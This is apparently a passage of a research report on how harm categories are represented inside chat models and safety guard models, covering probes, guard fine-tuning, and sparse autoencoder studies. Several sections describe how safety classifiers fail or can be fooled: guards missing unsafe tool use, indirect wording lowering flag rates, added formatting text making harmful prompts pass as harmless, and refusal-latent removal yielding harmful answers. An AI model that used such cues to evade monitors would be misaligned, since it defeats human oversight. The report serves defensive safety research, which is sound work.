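A category residual has no component along general harm at the layer where researchers calculate it, but Park and colleagues found that adding it there usually changes general harm at later layers. They added a residual at one layer, at the last token of a harmless instruction, and measured the cosine between the activations and the general harm vector at every later layer. Most residuals raised this cosine more than random directions that were also perpendicular to general harm. The effect was typically largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers, and it grew with the amount they added.

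The reason is that each layer computes new values from the old ones. Suppose one activation measures general harm and another measures something specific to hate, and the next layer updates general harm by the rule

new general harm = old general harm + 0.5 × ReLU(hate-specific signal)

A text with no general harm and a hate-specific signal of 1 has the activations (0, 1), so a probe for general harm reads 0 at this layer. After the next layer, the activations are (0.5, 1), and the same kind of probe reads 0.5. The two directions are perpendicular at both layers, but the network uses the hate-specific signal to calculate the general harm signal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, make the general point that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular.

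A chat model could plausibly detect particular signs of harm first and then combine them into a general judgement. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the activations for harmful prompts had almost no component along the harm direction in about the first eight layers. This component rose steadily through the middle layers, and the cosine similarity between the activations and the harm direction reached about 0.4 or more in the late layers. Harmless prompts showed no such rise. Three other families of language models behaved similarly.

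The random directions in Park and colleagues' experiment are a fairly weak control. A category residual is a difference between real texts, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that language models respond more to changes along the direction of a single concept than to mixtures of concepts. Residuals, whatever they represent, might therefore affect later layers more than random directions do. A stricter control would add directions for harmless subjects, such as cooking or football, that have the same length and are perpendicular to general harm. If those raised general harm less than the hate residual does, the increase would be specific to harmful content.

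The layer at which an activation probe reads affects which errors it makes. A probe that reads only general harm at an early layer would miss a text whose signs of hate the model has not yet combined into a representation of harm. At a later layer, the probe might catch that text, but it would also flag any harmless text in which the model had given signs of hate too much weight.

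## What measurements inside guard models show

Park and colleagues measured category residuals in chat models. Fine-tuning a language model into a guard could rearrange its harm directions, so researchers need to measure guards separately. Few have done so, and nearly all of them compared harmful text with harmless text rather than one harm category with another.

### How further training changes a guard

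Companies sometimes adapt a guard model to their own field by training it further on harmless data. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this damages three guards: Llama Guard 3 8B, WildGuard (built on Mistral 7B) and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 2B. The researchers trained each guard on 2,000 examples from Alpaca and compared its activations before and after, using the last token of 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts.

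Their Fisher score divides the distance between the two groups by the spread within them:

Fisher score = |m_harmful − m_harmless| / (s_harmful + s_harmless)

where m is a group's average activations and s is its average spread. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the arrangement of the prompts before and after training. For each version of the guard, one subtracts the average activations and makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of prompts. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if the arrangement is the same apart from rotation and overall size, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

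The researchers also defined a "safety subspace" at each layer. They subtracted each group's average from its prompts' activations, then appended 32 copies of the difference between the two averages, each multiplied by five. The subspace consists of the 32 leading directions of a singular value decomposition of this data. The copies ensure that the harmful–harmless difference ranks near the top. The remaining directions mostly describe differences among prompts within a group, so much of the subspace may have little to do with safety.

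To protect the guard models, Hossain and colleagues repeated the training with a penalty on changes inside the subspace. The penalty is strongest along directions where the prompts' activations are large, and it increases when it conflicts with the training task. The table shows the results at the last layer.

| Guard | Version | Refusals | Fisher score | Distance between groups | CKA with original |
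|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | original | 85% | 0.68 | 12.19 | 1.00 |
| | further trained | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | trained with penalty | 75% | 0.55 | 11.36 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | original | 5% | 0.62 | 12.34 | 1.00 |
| | further trained | 15% | 0.47 | 9.97 | 0.83 |
| | trained with penalty | 25% | 0.54 | 11.25 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | original | 35% | 0.97 | 11.03 | 1.00 |
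| | further trained | 5% | 1.01 | 7.94 | 0.83 |
| | trained with penalty | 20% | 1.08 | 8.64 | 0.86 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the Fisher score and CKA predict a guard's behaviour better than how much its activations change. Only Granite Guardian's results clearly fit this conclusion. WildGuard refused far less after training, although its Fisher score rose slightly. The distance between its two groups fell by 28%, but the spread within them fell by about as much, so the groups remained about as easy to separate as before. Llama Guard's Fisher score fell while its refusals rose.

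The refusal rate is a poor measure of a guard's behaviour because a guard's job is to label requests rather than refuse them. The researchers searched the guards' answers to 20 harmful prompts for keywords typical of a refusal, so each prompt counts for five percentage points. By this measure, the unmodified Llama Guard 3 refused one prompt, and 90% of its answers counted as ambiguous. A model trained on Alpaca also learns to carry out instructions, so a guard trained on it may stop writing verdicts but still be able to recognise harm.

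Granite Guardian's zeros are suspicious too. They mean that harmful and harmless prompts had almost the same average activations after about 190 training steps on harmless instructions. A numerical failure during training would also produce zeros.

The prompts are another weakness. The 40 harmful prompts include only 38 different texts, and the 40 harmless ones are 20 factual questions, repeated. Differences in subject and phrasing between the two sets therefore contribute to the Fisher score, as they did to the probes that Shah and colleagues trained against Alpaca. The penalty also used the same prompts as the measurements, so it is unsurprising that the geometry was preserved on them.

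For WildGuard, the study includes a better behavioural test with prompts from four benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 judged WildGuard's output harmful for 9.2% of prompts originally, 17.1% after training and 3.6% with the penalty. Hossain and colleagues break these rates down into 22 categories. After training, for example, the rate for malware and hacking rose from 10% to 40%, while the rate for fraud fell from 10% to zero. The percentages suggest that each category had only 10 or 16 prompts. The rates also measure how often WildGuard produced harmful output, not whether it mistook one category for another.

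### Whether guards store harm in few directions

Hossain and colleagues attribute Granite Guardian's collapse to specialisation. In their view, guards concentrate safety information in a few directions, which makes them efficient but fragile. If so, the guards' categories would be more likely to interfere with each other, as the classes did in the vision transformer that Stevinson and colleagues studied.

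The study uses a subspace of 32 directions for every guard, so it doesn't measure concentration directly. Its main evidence is the share of the activation change inside that subspace, which was 0.77 for Granite Guardian, 0.65 for WildGuard and 0.51 for Llama Guard. A random change in 4,096 dimensions would give about √(32/4096), or 0.09. Training therefore changed the activations mainly along directions in which the prompts already varied a lot, but these aren't necessarily safety directions.

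*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a single direction can account for much of a guard's verdict. To find this direction in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard 8B, Karne calculated the average difference between each guard's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, just before it wrote its verdict. Karne then tested harmful but indirectly worded requests, divided by whether a chat model had refused or answered them. Karne set the thresholds for both the direction and the guard's own score to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

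| Guard | Method | Flagged among refused requests | Flagged among answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | harm direction | 23% | 3% |
| | guard's own score | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | harm direction | 40% | 13% |
| | guard's own score | 55% | 26% |

In Llama Guard 3, a single general harm direction nearly matched the guard's detection rates, but it may not have flagged the same requests. Qwen3Guard evidently uses more than its general harm direction. Neither result shows how many directions the guards use to distinguish categories of harm, because a verdict of harmful or harmless needs only one number.

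In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about a large classifier, inferring that it spreads its representations of harm over a vast region. They trained toxicity classifiers from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, then drew a box around each classifier's last-layer activations for 9,900 toxic texts. The box for Llama contained only 23% of new toxic texts, compared with 83% for GPT-2.

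The number of dimensions explains much of this difference. A new text is inside the box only if it falls within the previous range on every axis, and on each axis it has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside. If the axes were independent, the text would be inside the box 86% of the time with 768 dimensions, the width of the standard small GPT-2, but only 44% of the time with 4,096. The remaining gap between 44% and 23% might reflect a real difference in how the models represent toxicity, but the experiment covers only one kind of harm.

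### Information that doesn't reach the verdict

A guard might distinguish harms well in its middle layers and lose some of the information before its verdict. The detector of Jiao and colleagues, SIREN, was designed on the assumption that guards waste information in this way. It works in four steps:

1. Average each layer's activations over all tokens of the text.
2. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. Keep the activations with the largest weights, up to a chosen share of the total weight (usually 60–90%).
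3. Multiply each layer's selected activations by a number between 0 for the layer with the worst probe and 1 for the layer with the best.
4. Join the results into one list and train a small neural network on it to label texts as harmful or harmless.

The table gives average F1 scores on seven benchmarks. For two pairs of models, Jiao and colleagues also trained SIREN on the guard's own activations.

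| Base model | Guard made from it | Guard's verdicts | SIREN on base model | SIREN on guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 81.7 | 85.6 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama Guard 3 1B | 70.7 | 85.7 | – |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3Guard 4B | 83.4 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | 77.0 | 86.3 | 87.1 |

Llama Guard 3 8B therefore contains enough information to score 87.1 on these benchmarks, 10 points more than its verdicts score. Almost all of this information was already in the base model, where SIREN scored 86.3. SIREN also needs relatively few activations. On Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 84.0 using 571 of about 32,700 activations and 85.7 using all of them. But the penalty tends to keep only one of several activations with the same information, so the unused activations may represent harm just as well.

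These scores don't show that the information disappears by the last layer, because SIREN uses that layer too. Testing this would require a detector trained on the last layer alone. Jiao and colleagues compared single layers in Qwen3 4B and found that the middle ones worked best. That result may not apply to guard models, because Qwen3 4B is a general language model whose last layers prepare it to predict the next word, while a guard's last layers prepare it to write a verdict.

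Differences between layers are also small. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) found that a probe on Qwen3 4B scored 80.9 at its best layer, the 22nd of 36, and 79.0 at the last. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) reports differences of about three percentage points between layers of general Qwen models, averaged over 14 harm categories. Later layers did slightly better in the instruction-tuned models.

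Much of the ten-point gap probably comes from the benchmarks' definitions of harm. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on about 237,000 examples from the same seven benchmarks they used to test it, whereas Llama Guard follows Meta's categories. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) found that small classifiers trained on single layers of language models, including Llama Guard 3, often separated safe from unsafe text better than GPT-4o after as few as 20 examples. The guard models themselves scored below GPT-4o. The small classifiers may have learned how each benchmark separates safe from unsafe text, since 20 examples are too few to teach them much about harm.

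A guard's performance also depends on its threshold. When Jiao and Anderson tested guards on records of AI agents at work, choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised Llama Guard 3's average score from 52.2 to 60.9 without changing its activations.

SIREN's advantage doesn't always carry over to new material. It outperformed the guards on a benchmark of reasoning texts it had not seen in training. But in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested it on cases about regulations such as data protection, and its AUROC was 0.70. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.69 when given the cases as prompts and 0.75 when given them as responses.

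### Two kinds of harm inside the same guard

Jiao and Anderson come closest to addressing whether guard models have separate directions for different harms. They studied Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and AgentDoG, a guard for AI agents that use software tools. They compared harmful content, such as instructions for weaponising a drone, with unsafe tool use, where an agent uses a tool in a way the situation doesn't justify.

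The data for each kind consisted of pairs of agent records, one safe and one unsafe. In each of the 180 tool-use pairs, the two records were identical except for the description of the tool the agent called. In one example, a login tool's fields were named "username" and "password" in the safe version and "u" and "p" in the unsafe one. In each of the 258 harmful-content pairs, the records shared a scenario and tools but differed in what the agent wrote.

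A guard ranks a pair correctly if it scores the unsafe record higher than the safe one, so guessing yields 50%. The guards' output scores ranked more than 70% of the harmful-content pairs correctly, but no more than about half of the tool-use pairs. The researchers also estimated a direction inside the guards by averaging the difference in internal activations between unsafe and safe records. When tested on pairs not used to estimate it, this direction ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly.

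The guards' output weights may explain why this information doesn't affect the verdict. Jiao and Anderson found that u − s, the direction a guard's last step uses to compare "unsafe" with "safe", was clearly aligned with the harmful-content direction but overlapped with the tool-use direction little more than a random direction would. Even a strong tool-use signal would therefore hardly change the score.

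A guard can thus miss a harm that its activations represent clearly, even without interference from other concepts. Jiao and Anderson describe the alignment without claiming to have shown that it causes the misses. It is also debatable whether these misses are errors, since Llama Guard's categories don't include badly labelled tools.

The two harm directions were nearly perpendicular in general Qwen and Llama models, but the researchers didn't measure the angle between them in the guards. Estimates of the same direction from different halves of the data had cosines of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so noise alone doesn't explain why the two harm directions overlap so little. In the guards, a direction for one harm ranked pairs of the other harm less accurately than pairs of its own.

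The two sets of pairs came from different benchmarks, which could by itself make their directions differ. Jiao and Anderson therefore repeated the test with a single benchmark and removed the direction that separated all unsafe records from safe ones. New probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind of harm and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other kind.

The first range shows that the guards distinguish the two harms by more than general harmfulness. The second range is less informative. If the removed direction is the average difference between all unsafe and safe records, the remainders of the harm directions must cancel, as the category residuals do, and with only two harms they point in exactly opposite directions. A probe for one harm will then tend to score the other below safe text, giving an AUROC under 0.5, whatever the angle between the original harm directions.

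### A harmless property that changes the verdict

Karne tested how explicitness, or how bluntly a request states its aim, affects Qwen3Guard's verdicts by changing the guard's activations directly. Karne had a language model write the same harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, then calculated the average change in the guard's activations from the least to the most explicit version. Adding this change to the activations for other indirect requests, without altering their text, made the guard flag many more of them.

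| Size of the change, compared with the average | Explicitness | Explicitness without its harm component | Explicitness from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The third column shows the effect after Karne removed the part of the explicitness direction that lay along the guard's harm direction. At half the average change, the increase in flagged requests fell from 65 percentage points to 31. Overlap with the harm direction therefore seems to account for about half of the effect at this strength, and other directions for the rest. The fourth column uses an explicitness direction estimated only from harmless requests. Its large effect suggests that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm.

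This is good causal evidence that a concept other than harm can alter a guard's verdict. It isn't evidence that the guard lacks dimensions, because blunt wording may have accompanied harmful requests in its training data. Karne's further training of Qwen3Guard supports this explanation. It used harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness, so that wording no longer predicted the label. The guard then detected 89% of the indirect harmful requests that the chat model answered, up from 24%, and flagged only 1.1% of indirectly worded harmless requests. The guard's width stayed the same, as it did when the developers of HaloGuard 2.0 corrected a different shortcut.

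### No measurements for individual categories

No published study appears to have measured directions for individual harm categories inside a guard model and related them to the categories the guard confuses. Hossain and colleagues pooled their harmful prompts, which cover violence, cybercrime, fraud, drugs and harassment. Jiao and Anderson compare two broad kinds of harm, and they explain misses rather than confusion between categories. Sawtell and colleagues trained classifiers to choose between several content-safety classes, which tests accuracy rather than the angles between directions. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports how well a general text encoder, not a guard, separates each of several kinds of harm from safe text, but it doesn't compare the kinds with each other.

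The usual benchmarks make this omission more likely. Their category lists differ, so researchers often reduce all labels to harmful or harmless. Jiao and colleagues did this, and they mention finer categories as future work.

The choice of token is another obstacle. Karne and Jiao and Anderson recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before a guard generates its first word. Llama Guard doesn't need to determine a category until it has generated "unsafe". Its activations for different categories might therefore be more similar at the end of the prompt than when it generates a category code, much as activations for different harms were more similar in chat models just before a refusal.

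The output layer would be a convenient place to start measuring because it can be small. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a compact guard that needs only 20 output tokens: "safe", "unsafe", the category numbers and a few symbols. With 2,048 activations per token, its output layer has 40,960 weights. For two category numbers i and j, the difference between their weights, uᵢ − uⱼ, determines which one scores higher.

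The angles between these lists would not alone show how similar the harms are, because the tokens are ordinary numerals and their weights partly reflect how the original language model used numbers. Inan and colleagues also shuffled the category numbers when they trained the first Llama Guard, so that model could not rely on a fixed link between a number and a harm. The experiment proposed earlier therefore combines the output weights with directions estimated from texts. Sparse autoencoders trained on a guard could extend the analysis to features finer than the official categories.

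## What sparse autoencoders and single neurons show about harm concepts

When researchers estimate a harm direction from labelled texts, they can find only concepts that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of latents without labels, and researchers then work out what a latent represents by examining which texts activate it. If a network stored hate and threats in superposition, an ideal SAE would give each concept its own latent, however much their directions overlapped.

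Real SAEs often fall short of this, and some of their failures look like overlap between harm concepts. In late 2026, several researchers argued that SAEs are mostly unnecessary because a network's individual neurons already have clear meanings.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of this report, the version that Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use is

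z = TopK(E(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

Here h is the list of activations for one token and b is a learned constant. The matrix E has one row per latent, so the encoder takes a dot product for each latent, much as a linear probe does. TopK keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. The columns of D are the latents' directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and the decoder adds them up:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

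Only k of the terms are nonzero. Apart from the constant, the sum has the same form as the one for features in superposition, and researchers hope that the latents match those features. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimise the average squared error, |h − ĥ|². Many other SAEs keep every positive result instead of the k largest, and add a penalty proportional to z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + … so that training favours few latents.

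In both versions, training depends only on how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations and how many latents it uses. It therefore doesn't penalize a latent for mixing two concepts if that latent helps reconstruct the activations accurately with few latents. The encoder is also simpler than the sparse decoders used in compressed sensing, which search for the best combination of features. It computes each latent's dot product once and discards the small ones.

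### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Splitting occurs when an SAE spreads one feature over several latents. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and had another language model describe the latents. Three latents at layer 17 had the same description, sexual exploitation and human trafficking. The model refused a request about child trafficking in English, and the three latents had activations of 0.62, 0.47 and 0.42. It answered the same request in Hindi, and the activations were 0, 0.18 and 0.34. A safety classifier that relied on the first latent alone would have missed the Hindi request. The three latents may represent real distinctions that the description leaves out, but otherwise a researcher who treated each as a separate harm concept would count one concept three times.

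Absorption creates exceptions in a general latent. Suppose a model stores general harm along g and fraud along f, two perpendicular directions of length 1. Fraudulent texts have the activations g + f, and other harmful texts have g. An SAE could represent fraud with two latents, one along each direction. But it can reconstruct the same activations with a single latent along g + f, provided that the general harm latent stays silent. An encoder row of g − f achieves this:

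harmful text without fraud: (g − f)·g = 1

fraudulent text: (g − f)·(g + f) = 1 − 1 = 0

This arrangement is just as accurate and uses fewer latents, so training favours it. The resulting latent would respond to violence, drugs and hate but never to fraud. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't represent fraud as harmful. A classifier based on the latent would miss fraud, even though general harm is present at full strength in the activations for fraud.

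Weng and colleagues asked the chat model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites and recorded three latents that respond to such sites. The latents were almost inactive for OnlyFans, although the model consistently described it as an adult site. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model relied on features they had not observed, or that it associated the site only weakly with explicit content. Absorption could explain the first possibility, if a latent specific to OnlyFans had taken over the general signal.

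Hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents for concepts that often occur together. Suppose it has a latent for threats but none for hate, and the model stores the two concepts along perpendicular directions t and e of length 1. Half of the threatening texts are also hateful, so the activations are t for one half and t + e for the other. If the latent's direction is t and its activation is always 1, the squared error is 0 for half of the texts and 1 for the rest, or 0.5 on average. If its direction is t + 0.5e instead, the error is 0.25 for every text. Training therefore tilts the latent towards hate until its cosine with e is about 0.45, although t and e are perpendicular in the model.

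An SAE can thus hide a concept that the model represents, or show overlap that the model doesn't have. A larger dictionary reduces hedging because it has room for a separate hate latent, but it also has more specific latents that can absorb general ones. Training settings matter as well. Weng and colleagues trained SAEs on the same layer-17 activations with different values of k and counted the latents related to pornography, politics, violence or terror:

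| Latents active at once (k) | Safety-related latents |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

The overlap between latents also varied with k. It was smallest at a k of about 500, although the SAE had the most safety-related latents at 200. The model was the same throughout, so neither the number of harm latents nor the angles between them directly measure how it stores harm.

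### SAEs trained on safety classifiers

Few researchers have applied SAEs to safety classifiers. Finke and Zollikofer (2025), in *Training Sparse Autoencoders on Prompt-Guard*, trained them on Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, a small model that detects attempts to manipulate a chatbot, and released the weights and code. Prompt-Guard doesn't sort text into hate, fraud or self-harm, so its latents can't show how those categories overlap. Researchers could use the same method on other classifiers.

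Fang and colleagues studied Qwen3Guard 8B, a guard model for harmful content. Their method, NExT-Guard, checks a chatbot's reply while the chatbot is writing it. It uses an SAE trained on the guard or on the general model the guard is based on. For each latent, the researchers took the highest activation in every sample text and calculated a score from these values. The score is like Hossain and colleagues' Fisher score, but for one latent at a time. It is positive only if the latent is more active on unsafe texts than on safe ones. The researchers typically kept the 32 latents with the highest scores. At each new token, NExT-Guard multiplies the activations of these latents by their scores, adds up the results and stops the reply if the total exceeds a threshold.

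| Benchmark | Text judged | Qwen3Guard 8B, F1 | NExT-Guard, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | prompts | 75.0 | 88.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | prompts | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | prompts | 96.9 | 99.5 |
| SafeRLHF | responses | 63.2 | 88.8 |
| BeaverTails | responses | 84.8 | 81.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | responses | 85.1 | 82.9 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that guards contain more information about risk than appears in their verdicts. Jiao and colleagues drew the same conclusion from the neurons selected for their SIREN detector. The evidence for responses is mixed, because NExT-Guard's higher average comes entirely from SafeRLHF and it did worse than the guard on the other two benchmarks. Fang and colleagues also chose the latents using labelled examples from public safety benchmarks, so part of the improvement may come from learning how such benchmarks define harm.

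Latents from layer 9 gave F1 scores about 20 points lower than latents from layer 18, while layer 27 did about as well as layer 18. Latents from the middle or late layers of Qwen3 8B, the general model without guard training, still gave F1 scores between 80 and 85.

Fang and colleagues also tested each latent as a detector of violence, sexual content, privacy violations or criminal planning. Latents with a high s tended to have better precision and recall in these categories. But s measures the difference between unsafe and safe text, so it favours latents that respond to many kinds of harm. To test whether the guard keeps its categories apart, researchers would need to choose latents that separate one category from the others and compare them with the guard's category errors.

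### SAEs trained on chat models

Safe-SAIL describes harm-related latents in a chat model in the most detail. Weng and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of queries. One query in each pair contained a sensitive concept, and the other omitted it but kept the wording as similar as possible. They selected latents that responded mainly to the query with the concept. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, then described each latent using texts that activated it strongly or weakly.

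The researchers linked 309 latents across five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to pornography. These included latents for content tags, website addresses, platform names and slang for sex workers. The chat model therefore represents many details that guards group into one category. This somewhat supports the idea that any shortage of dimensions comes from thousands of fine-grained features rather than a dozen official categories.

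However, 309 doesn't measure how many pornography concepts the model has, because the five SAEs had about 102,000 latents in total, a feature may appear in several layers, and splitting adds duplicates. The descriptions are also rough. When a language model used them to predict where latents would be active, the correlation with the actual activations averaged 0.33 across the five layers, which means the predictions explained about a tenth of the variation. Because the queries in each pair differed in subject, the latents may also represent pornography as a topic rather than as a harm, so a question about how to block adult websites could activate many of them.

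Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, reached a seemingly worrying result with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, another chat model. They trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on 1,500 harmful prompts. Only 473 latents were active enough to analyse. Of these, 339 mostly responded to punctuation, common words or a phrase that appeared in every prompt, which left 134 that responded to meaningful words. For each of these, the researchers found the prompts containing its ten strongest activations and listed their harm categories:

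| Category | Meaningful latents, out of 134 |
|---|---|
| Illegal activities and other dangers | 131 |
| Hate, including discrimination | 87 |
| Privacy violations and data leaks | 74 |
| False or misleading information | 70 |
| Risks to users' mental health or safety | 34 |
| No category | 27 |

The average latent appears in more than three categories. Aswal and Hudelot take this as confirmation that SAEs only partly separate the concepts a language model mixes together.

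Unequal category sizes could explain the numbers just as well. If a latent's ten prompts were a random sample, and a share q of all prompts belonged to some category, the chance that at least one of the ten fell into it would be

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

This reaches 98%, or 131 of 134 latents, when q is only 32%. The illegal-activities category probably had a share larger than 32%, since it contains more than 50 of the roughly 80 labels in the data, including gambling and climate change. Aswal and Hudelot also attribute the 131 to the category's size. Latents unrelated to any harm category could have produced that number.

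The SAE also used activations from the model's first layer, which mostly reflect individual words. One supposedly meaningful latent responded to "systems", "prices", "market", "vulnerabilities", "implementing" and "animals", among other words, and "systems" can occur in a prompt about any crime. The 20-point difference between layers in NExT-Guard, although from other models, suggests that a middle layer would have been more informative. The SAE was also trained for only 300 steps. A small dictionary for an early layer is enough to explain the result, so the result is weak evidence that the chat model mixes its harm concepts.

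The 134 latents were nevertheless poor detectors individually. Flagging every prompt that activated at least one of them caught 92.8% of harmful test prompts but also flagged 91.2% of harmless ones, even at the researchers' best threshold for this rule. The SAE was trained only on harmful prompts, so its training did not teach it to separate them from harmless text. Requiring at least eight latents to be active on the same token lowered the rates to 78.8% of harmful prompts and 21.6% of harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

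### Latents as harm detectors

Researchers have also tested whether classifiers work better with SAE latents than with the activations the SAE computes them from. If superposition seriously hindered harm detection, separating the features first should help.

An early study at Anthropic seemed to support this. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on general language models to recognise prompts related to bioweapons, using either SAE latents or the activations directly. On prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded in unusual formats, the AUROC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with activations. The activation-based classifier also classified a harmless question about pneumonia differently in ordinary spelling and in texting shorthand, while the latent-based one labelled both versions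 correctly.

The advantage did not hold in a test with Claude 3 Sonnet on prompts written by people, where the classifiers using activations did slightly better. Bricken and colleagues also trained classifiers on the SAE's reconstruction error, h − ĥ, and these performed about as well as the others. If the latents had captured all the relevant features, this error should have contained little information about bioweapons.

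The latents proved more useful for explaining mistakes. One latent responded to instructions about how to format a text, and the latent-based classifier treated it as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless because such instructions were more common in the harmless training examples. When the researchers took 300 harmful prompts and added text that activated this latent, both kinds of classifier labelled nearly all of them harmless. The activation-based classifier had learned the same accidental cue, but only the latents made it easy to find. This kind of error can occur without interference between features, since a classifier can learn the cue from an imbalance in its training data.

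In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more demanding test on the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent, then tested them on prompts from other datasets with methods of disguise not used in training. Some harmless test prompts contained harmful wording but only asked the model to do something harmless with it, such as repeat it in capital letters. A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on data like its training set and about 0.999 on the new data.

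No single latent could separate even the training examples well. Probes using about 20 latents fitted the training data but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of this gap. To check whether the SAE was discarding information, the researchers trained linear probes on its reconstruction, ĥ. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations when tested on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the new data.

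Smith and colleagues consider several explanations: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, the SAE may lack some of the relevant latents, or the latents for accidental cues may be as easy for a probe to use as those for harm. If harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, the general harm direction in chat models may be a sum of many features, even though a linear probe can read it as a single feature. Harm categories could then overlap because they share several of those features, such as danger and hostility.

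The experiment also shows how well a linear probe can detect harm despite any superposition, but the researchers had first used the SAE to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, contained questions. Shah and colleagues also took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, as did Maruyama and Pace, so differences in punctuation could have affected their harm directions.

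After these results, the Google DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely into components and now focuses on nearer-term safety work.

### Testing latents by changing them

An SAE that misses some features might still identify directions that control a model's behaviour. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 chat models in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* They removed latents similar to the model's refusal direction and measured how often the model then gave coherent, harmful answers. For comparison, they changed the activations along the refusal direction itself.

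The outcome depended on how the researchers matched the two methods. When the total change to the activations was equal, removing latents from Gemma 2 9B was more effective at producing harmful answers. But the researchers removed latents at only one layer and spread the other change over all layers. When they made both changes at the same layer, removing latents produced fewer harmful answers than the other change at every strength, by up to 29 percentage points. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, removing latents had a large advantage over the change spread across all layers. The same-layer results for Gemma 2 9B show that this advantage need not come from the latents.

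Removing many latents also made the output incoherent, and Llama Guard 3 1B labelled some of this text as unsafe. A second classifier's labels for the same Gemma 2 2B outputs hardly agreed with Llama Guard's. Researchers who change a model's activations and measure the outcome with a safety classifier can therefore mistake damage to the model for harmful behaviour.

These results concern refusal in chat models, not the separation of harm categories, but they affect the Llama Guard experiment proposed earlier. If researchers remove a "hate" latent to see whether the guard stops confusing threats with hate, they should compare the result with that of an equally large change at the same layer along a direction estimated from labelled texts.

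An SAE may score well without meaningful latents. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

Random directions can be useful partly because a few latents are chosen from a large dictionary. Among 20,480 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the sizes in Safe-SAIL, a typical one has a cosine of about 0.02 with a given harm direction, and even the best match has a cosine of only about 0.09. But the sum of the 32 best matches, weighted by their cosines, has a cosine of about 0.38. If the harm signal is strong, a classifier based on this sum could perform well, although none of the 32 directions represents anything in particular.

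NExT-Guard and similar methods select latents in much the same way, so their accuracy doesn't show that the latents match concepts in the model. A useful control would repeat the selection with an SAE whose directions stayed nearly random. Only the trained SAE's additional accuracy over this control would be evidence that it had found something about harm.

### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. These neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block within each layer of a language model. Each neuron computes a number from the model's activations, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that describing a language model's computations takes no more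 of these neurons than SAE features.

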